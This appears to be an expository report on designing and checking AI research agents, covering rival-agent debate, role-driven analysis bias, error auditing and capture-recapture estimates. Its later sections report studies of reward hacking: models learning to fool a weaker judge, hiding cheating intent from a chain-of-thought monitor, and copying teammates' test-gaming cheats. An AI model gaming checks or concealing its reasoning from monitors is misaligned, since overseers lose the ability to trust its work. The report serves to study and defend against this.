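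Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) built an earlier system, described in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, that assigned agents to three theories of how people sort things into categories. The agents recorded their predictions, and the system ran whichever experiment it expected to be most informative. All the data were simulated. The system always identified the true theory when there was no noise, but once more than 10% of responses were random, it could no longer identify RULEX, a theory in which people learn a rule and its exceptions, when RULEX was true. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the software that wrote the models was better at expressing the other two theories. A laboratory should therefore ask someone who knows a theory to check the agent's version of it before the test.

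### Giving way too early

Language models often agree with whoever they are talking to. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes how a debating agent can abandon a correct answer to match the others' wrong one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this largely to training that rewards models for being agreeable. It cites experiments in which groups of agents became less accurate as they debated, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. It also finds that copies of one model correct themselves better alone than in an unguided debate.

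In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of AI judges discussed their answers. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct judges had been more confident. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

In a collaboration, agents that concede too early may accept a test that favours the rival, or merge the two explanations into a vague compromise that no result could contradict. Each agent should write its predictions before it sees the other's, and concede only after the test.

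### Arguing a side against the evidence

Agents can also follow their role too closely. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included one short paragraph assigning it a view for or against immigration, and all the agents had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

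The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs. The gap between the two sides' average estimates was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relationship with welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained, which could only have come from the agents' choices.

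In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents found a similar negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The agent told to oppose immigration took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the agent told to favour immigration attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

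Each of these choices is defensible, so reviewers rarely objected. An AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 analyses on four topics, with no significant difference between the sides. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training checked 40 of the analyses, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31. A red team that reads only the final report would probably miss the effect of the assigned role.

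In almost 5,000 runs with four other models, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a smaller effect of belief, with only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and those told it was implausible. But when the instructions encouraged agents to search for support, the share that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than among the most sceptical agents, depending on the dataset. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues required ten rounds of analysis, which could have let a small initial bias grow.

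Both experiments suggest that an agent assigned to defend a hypothesis should not do the final analysis. It can propose a test and make predictions, but an agent without a side should run the test, using one analysis fixed in advance. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should look for ways a claim can fail instead of building the best case for it. A rival agent's instructions should therefore ask for the test most likely to separate the two explanations, not for evidence that its own is right.

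### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not find the answer alone might still recognise the better argument. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer.

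By 2024, results on debate were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, but much less when the judge had the same information. Debate is therefore less promising when the arbiter already has the full run record.

Elasky and colleagues tested that position with programming and logic problems. A model proposed a solution, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge's score improved over consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

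| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so on problems like these a single independent critique is as useful as a debate and costs less.

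In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, human judges read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The debates corrected some of these beliefs, and the rate at which judges chose the right one of two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that fall.

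A model trained on debates can also learn to win by exploiting the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdict as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training with the judge alone.

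In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A 150-word limit prevented this. Rival agents that write for an arbiter should have the same short limit, although it may cut off a complicated but valid argument.

### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist uses simulated debates to decide which hypotheses are worth testing. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how its agents generate hypotheses, compare them in pairs and revise the best ones. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, that rises when it wins a comparison. Under the usual formula, a hypothesis rated d points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, or about 76% for a lead of 200 points.

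An Elo rating measures how often a model prefers a hypothesis, which may have little to do with whether the hypothesis is true. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. This supports using the ratings on questions that already have answers, but it is weaker evidence about new hypotheses.

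Experts ranked Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three other models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence about individual hypotheses. Oncologists chose five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's top suggestions for treating a type of leukaemia, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of three less-studied candidates had a clear effect. But every drug tested was both highly ranked and selected by experts, so these results cannot show whether the tournament ranked the better drugs higher.

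The order in which a judge reads two proposals can also decide the winner. In *CodeHOI* (2026), which used AI judges to compare computer-generated scenes, reversing the order changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of the preferences of four current models. Asking Co-Scientist's ranking agent to simulate a scientific debate almost eliminated this bias. A laboratory can also have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree.

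### A test with swapped sides

In a hypothetical example, electricity prices rose faster in counties with new data centres than in similar counties without them. Explanation A is that the data centres pushed prices up. Explanation B is that companies built them in growing counties, where grid upgrades were already making electricity more expensive.

1. **Hold back data.** The laboratory has 180 counties with data centres. It gives the agents data on 120 and keeps the other 60 hidden. The hidden data should be newer than the models' training, because some agents in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.
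2. **Assign the sides.** Model X defends A, and model Y, from another company, defends B. Each writes down what its explanation implies before reading the other's account.
3. **Agree on a test.** The agents compare how much faster prices rose than in similar counties before and after each data centre opened. If A is right, the gap should widen by about two percentage points a year. If B is right, it should barely change. If the change varies between counties with a standard deviation of four points, the average over 60 counties has a standard error of 4 / √60, or about 0.5. The two predictions are then about four standard errors apart, so the test can separate them.
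4. **Record the forecasts.** Each agent gives a probability for every possible result, as in the table below. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol for logging an agent's hypotheses, tests and changes of belief, which could also hold these forecasts.
5. **Run the test.** A third agent runs the agreed analysis on the hidden counties, without knowing which side hopes for which result.
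6. **Swap the sides.** New copies of both models, which have not seen the result, repeat steps 2 to 5 with X defending B and Y defending A.

| Change in the gap after opening | Forecast if A is right | Forecast if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 points a year | 10% | 70% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 points | 30% | 20% |
| More than 1.5 points | 60% | 10% |

Suppose the gap widens by only 0.3 points. That result was seven times as likely under B as under A, so an observer who started with even odds should give A a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%.

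If B also wins after the swap, the outcome does not depend on which model defended it. If A wins instead, model Y has won both times, and the laboratory should find out how Y's choice of test differed between the runs. For example, the pair may have agreed on a different comparison group.

The laboratory can also ask each agent, after its test, how likely it now thinks A is.

| | When defending A | When defending B |
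|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40% | 5% |
| Model Y | 35% | 10% |

Agents defending A give it an average probability of 37.5%, and those defending B give it 7.5%, so the role shifts the answer by 30 percentage points. But even A's defenders rate it as probably wrong, which means the evidence outweighed the role. If the averages had been 80% and 20%, the answers would have followed the role, and the laboratory should then rely only on the test result and the forecasts.

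The laboratory can also repeat the exercise on shuffled data, as Miao and colleagues did. If it randomly reassigns the opening dates among the counties, any remaining difference between the two sides' conclusions comes from their roles or from chance.

At $1.68 per run, 20 runs with each assignment of sides would cost about $67. The repeats show how consistent the agents are, but all of them use the same 60 counties, so 40 wins for B are not 40 independent pieces of evidence about electricity prices. Someone who could choose which of the 40 runs to report could probably find one that supports the conclusion they prefer, so the laboratory should report every run.

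Both explanations may be wrong. *GRACE* (2026), which describes an agent system for particle physics, outlines plans for an arena in which some agents defend hypotheses, others try to refute them and a few look for ideas the others have missed. It does not yet establish whether the arena produces new insights. In the example, an agent assigned to neither explanation might suggest that utilities changed how they divide costs between customers in the same year that many data centres opened.

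No study has directly tested this whole design on a real research dispute. AutoCog ran new experiments but did not use swapped sides to measure the effect of the role. Miao and colleagues measured that effect, but their agents never had to agree on a test with a rival. Carro and colleagues swapped the sides in their 2025 debates, but those debates ended in a judge's verdict. A single agent that has to consider both explanations would be simpler and cheaper, and it is also unknown whether two rivals do better.

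A laboratory could compare rival agents with a single agent on simulated price data, where it knows which explanation is true. If the rivals identified the true explanation in 85 of 100 datasets and the single agent in 75 of another 100, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The laboratory would need several hundred datasets to tell whether an advantage of that size was real.

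## Acting on the reports and estimating what was missed

Suppose research agents have written 1,000 papers for a laboratory, which wants to release 200 of them and expects other researchers to rely on about 20. At three working days per paper, people would need 3,000 days to review all 1,000. The laboratory can instead run quick checks on every paper and reserve human review for papers in which an error would do more harm.

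### An order of work for 1,000 papers

The costs below are illustrative. They price a person's time at $75 an hour and assume that rerunning an analysis takes little computing power.

| Step | What it covers | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | All 1,000 papers | $5 | $5,000 |
| Red team | The 200 papers for release | $170 | $34,000 |
| Bounty | The 20 papers that others will rely on | $1,500 | $30,000 |
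| Joint test | Three pairs of conflicting results | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Human audit | 60 papers chosen at random | $1,800 | $108,000 |

Automatic checks come first so that people don't spend hours on faults that a program can find. Software can trace numbers to their files, compare the finished runs with the plan and confirm that cited papers exist. *ScientistCrew* points out that an agent cannot pass such checks by arguing. An AI checker can then look for other errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that automated verifiers with access to the logs caught nearly all planted execution failures, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code.

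The red team works before release, so the laboratory can correct a paper before it misleads anyone. The $170 pays for AI critics and two hours of a person's time. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. The person should therefore focus on whether the study could answer its question and whether its conclusions claim more than the evidence supports.

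A bounty can attract people who know things the laboratory's own checkers don't, but somebody has to judge every report. A bounty therefore makes sense only for papers whose errors would spread into other work. The $1,500 covers six reports at $150 each and $600 in payouts.

Checkers may find no error in either of two papers with conflicting results. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe such a conflict in a population of some ten thousand agents. One lab of agents reported that growing a language model from a smaller trained one took about 30% less computing power than training one from scratch to the same quality. Several labs that had never exchanged a message tested the underlying claim and disagreed, so the person in charge invited proposals for a study to settle it. An earlier lab had found that the verdict on such a result could depend on how one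 counted the computing power. Before funding a joint test, a laboratory should check that the two papers measure the same thing.

The random audit draws from all 1,000 papers, whether or not the laboratory plans to release them or anyone has complained about them, so its results apply to the whole batch. Auditing may also make producers more careful. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated 100 competing laboratories in which the most productive had "child" laboratories that copied their habits. Without audits, quality almost always collapsed. Auditing about 2% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations, at an estimated $169 per published paper. Most of the benefit depended on the assumption that audited laboratories, and those related to them, would take more care. The prospect of an audit may lead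 an agent's operator to choose a better model or write better instructions, though it will not make the agent itself work harder.

As reports arrive, the laboratory should merge duplicates, send reports that allege a major error to the arbiter first, and hold back the papers concerned. After each confirmed error, it should search the rest of the batch for the same fault, because agents that use the same script will repeat its mistakes.

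### Capture and recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch are marked. The same method can estimate how many errors two checkers have both missed. Suppose checker A finds 40 errors, checker B finds 30, and 20 of the errors are on both lists.

| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| **A found** | 20 | 20 |
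| **A missed** | 10 | ? |

A found 20 of B's 30 errors, or two-thirds. If A finds two-thirds of all errors, its 40 errors imply a total of about 60. The general formula is

total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The checkers have found 50 different errors between them, so about 10 remain. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) calculates the number that neither checker found directly. It multiplies the number of errors only A found by the number only B found, then divides by the number both found, which here gives 20 × 10 / 20 = 10.

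This estimate assumes that the checkers miss errors independently, so it is too low if they share blind spots. If the papers also contain 15 omissions that neither checker can notice, the true total is 75 and 25 errors remain, but the table would be the same and the estimate of remaining errors would still be 10.

AI checkers are especially likely to cause this problem. *PROBE* (2026) compared the software bugs that coding agents found with those that the software's maintainers had fixed. When GPT-5.6 Luna found a maintainer-fixed bug in all nine of its runs, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too, compared with 5% when Luna never found it. The findings of two such checkers would overlap heavily, so the estimated number of missed bugs would be low even if they had missed most of what people would find.

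Pairing an AI checker with a person reduces shared blind spots but can make the estimate unstable, because the two may find few of the same errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs. If A and B had only two errors in common, the formula would give a total of 600, and a third shared error would cut it to 400. A small overlap may also mean that the checkers were looking for different things. The laboratory should give both the same list of error types and make a separate estimate for each type with enough errors.

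False alarms inflate the estimate because a second checker seldom repeats them. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this on code from the Riemann hypothesis proof, where they could count every use of a definition exactly. A text search with 82% precision produced an estimate 1.22 times the true number. The laboratory should therefore count only errors that an arbiter has confirmed.

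The estimates are more accurate with more checkers. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on documents with known defects that software professionals at NASA had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were usually too low. With four or more, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error of 5 to 16%. The inspectors were people, so four copies of one AI model would probably give worse estimates.

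With two AI checkers, then, 10 is best read as a minimum. It is a good reason to check again, but the laboratory should not tell the next checker to look for 10 errors. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-5.4 the true number of errors raised its score for reporting the right number from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the errors stayed at 0.20.

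A laboratory that has tested its checker can also estimate the total number of errors by taking the number the checker found and dividing it by the checker's recall. If the checker finds 12 wrong citations and its recall for them is 40%, there are probably about 30 in total. Litvak suggests a similar correction but points out that it fails for errors that no system catches, because there is no count to scale up.

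### The rule of three

Only the random audit provides much evidence about errors that every checker missed. Suppose people audit 300 randomly chosen papers and find no serious error. If 1% of all such papers had one, the chance of choosing 300 sound papers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the papers have a serious error.

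If none of n sampled papers has a serious error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious errors is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works well when n is more than 30.

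| Papers audited, none with a serious error | Upper limit on the true rate | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | $108,000 |
| 100 | 3% | $180,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $540,000 |

The audit in the last row costs almost three times as much as the whole programme for the 1,000 papers. A laboratory that produces several batches could audit 60 papers from each and combine the results after five batches, as long as the agents and checks stay the same.

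The rule also assumes that the auditors catch every serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers to check how thorough a study's search for harm was before relying on a count of zero. If auditors catch a share r of serious errors, the limit becomes 3 / (r × n). If r is 75% and the auditors find no serious errors in 300 papers, the limit is 1.3%, not 1%. If the auditors share a blind spot with the agents, the audit sets no limit on errors of that kind. The laboratory can estimate r by mixing papers with planted errors into the sample.

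Auditors are currently likely to find at least one serious error, given that an AI checker reported a severe error in 842 of the 1,000 APE papers. If they find serious errors in six of 60 papers, the best estimate of the share of papers with serious errors is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 20%.

The laboratory can use that estimate to work out what share of the papers it releases without human review would be flawed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) multiplies the overall error rate by the share of flawed papers that reviewers never see, then divides by the share of all papers that they never see. If the overall error rate is 10% and an AI checker sends people 30% of the papers, including 80% of the flawed ones, the error rate among the rest is 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.70, or about 3%.

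### Using the checker's reports as a reward

A developer could train a research agent to write papers that draw fewer reports from the checker. The agent can do this by making fewer errors or by making errors that the checker misses, and it gets the same reward either way. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes the general problem, reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the research.

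Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors and the checker finds 80. After training, the checker finds only 8 and misses 40, up from 20. Reports have fallen by 90%, but errors have fallen by only about half, to 48. The checker's recall has fallen from 80% to 17%, so the test the laboratory ran before training no longer applies.

Punishing the behaviour can also teach an agent to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. When the developers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily against it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in the reasoning, so the monitor was no longer useful.

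The same thing can happen without training. If an agent may resubmit a paper until it passes, and each flawed version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 flawed versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The laboratory should limit the number of attempts and record them all. Producers can also write papers in ways that mislead AI reviewers, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

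Some checks should therefore stay hidden from the producer and from anyone who trains it or writes its instructions. If the visible checker's reports fall from eight per paper to one while a hidden checker's fall only from six to five, the producer has mostly learned to satisfy the visible checker. The laboratory still has to correct errors that the hidden checker finds, but can give that job to people or to a separate agent. Once the producer learns what a hidden check looks for, the laboratory needs a new one.

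### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent can also learn from other agents' work how to pass a check. Vaid tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code that singled out the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

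Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put Luna agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

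Rejecting a cheat only weakly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that passes the test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

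Vaid planted the cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to research papers. But something similar could easily happen in a batch of papers if a bug in an automatic check rejects correct ones. The papers that pass will then include some whose agents found a way round the check, and other agents can copy what they did.

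Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has tested whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading, but it would take little effort to try. Using a new agent for each paper may also help. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. New agents that took over with only the old agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

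### Correcting and withdrawing papers

For a minor error, a dated correction is enough. After a moderate error, the laboratory should also notify anyone who has used the affected result. If the main conclusion is no longer supported, the laboratory should withdraw the paper but leave it readable, with the reason at the top, so that people who relied on it can see what went wrong.

The remedy also depends on how the error arose. If a number is real but in the wrong place, like most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced, the laboratory can replace it with the correct one from its files and check whether the conclusion still holds. If the agent made the number up, the laboratory may need to run a new experiment, and it has reason to recheck the agent's other papers.

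Human researchers seldom withdraw papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira report about four retractions per 10,000 papers in 2018 and 20 per 10,000 in 2022. A laboratory that releases agents' papers should plan for a much higher rate. If it released 200 papers and 5% turned out to have a false main result, it would have to withdraw ten, which is 25 times the 2022 rate.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes treating publication as a provisional judgement. The record would show whether each published claim still stands and would link each correction to later work that depends on the claim. Such a record matters more when agents build on one another's papers within days. If 12 later papers use a withdrawn estimate, a program can mark them all as under review. Agents can then rerun the analyses with the corrected value so that readers know which conclusions change, perhaps only two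 of them.

### Who answers for an agent's error

An agent cannot compensate anyone, and the company behind its model may have withdrawn that model by the time someone finds an error. The laboratory that releases a paper should therefore answer for it, through a named person with the power to stop the release. That person should be able to show which checks the laboratory ran, what they found and why it released the paper anyway, but need not have read every line. Saying that an AI checker passed the paper is a poor defence if nobody had measured how often the checker catches that kind of error.

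A duty to correct an error need not imply blame, so people can have that duty even for faults they had no realistic way to find. A laboratory that ran sensible checks and corrected the paper promptly has behaved well, even if the error was serious. A bounty hunter is responsible for inventing evidence, an arbiter for ignoring it, and a company that sells a checker is responsible for the recall it advertises.

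To establish what happened, the laboratory needs records that identify each agent. In the population that Asaria and colleagues describe, an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing full run records at least temporarily. The laboratory should keep them for as long as others rely on the resulting paper. If the records show that a particular combination of model, instructions and tools caused a serious error, the laboratory can stop using that combination and recheck every paper it produced.
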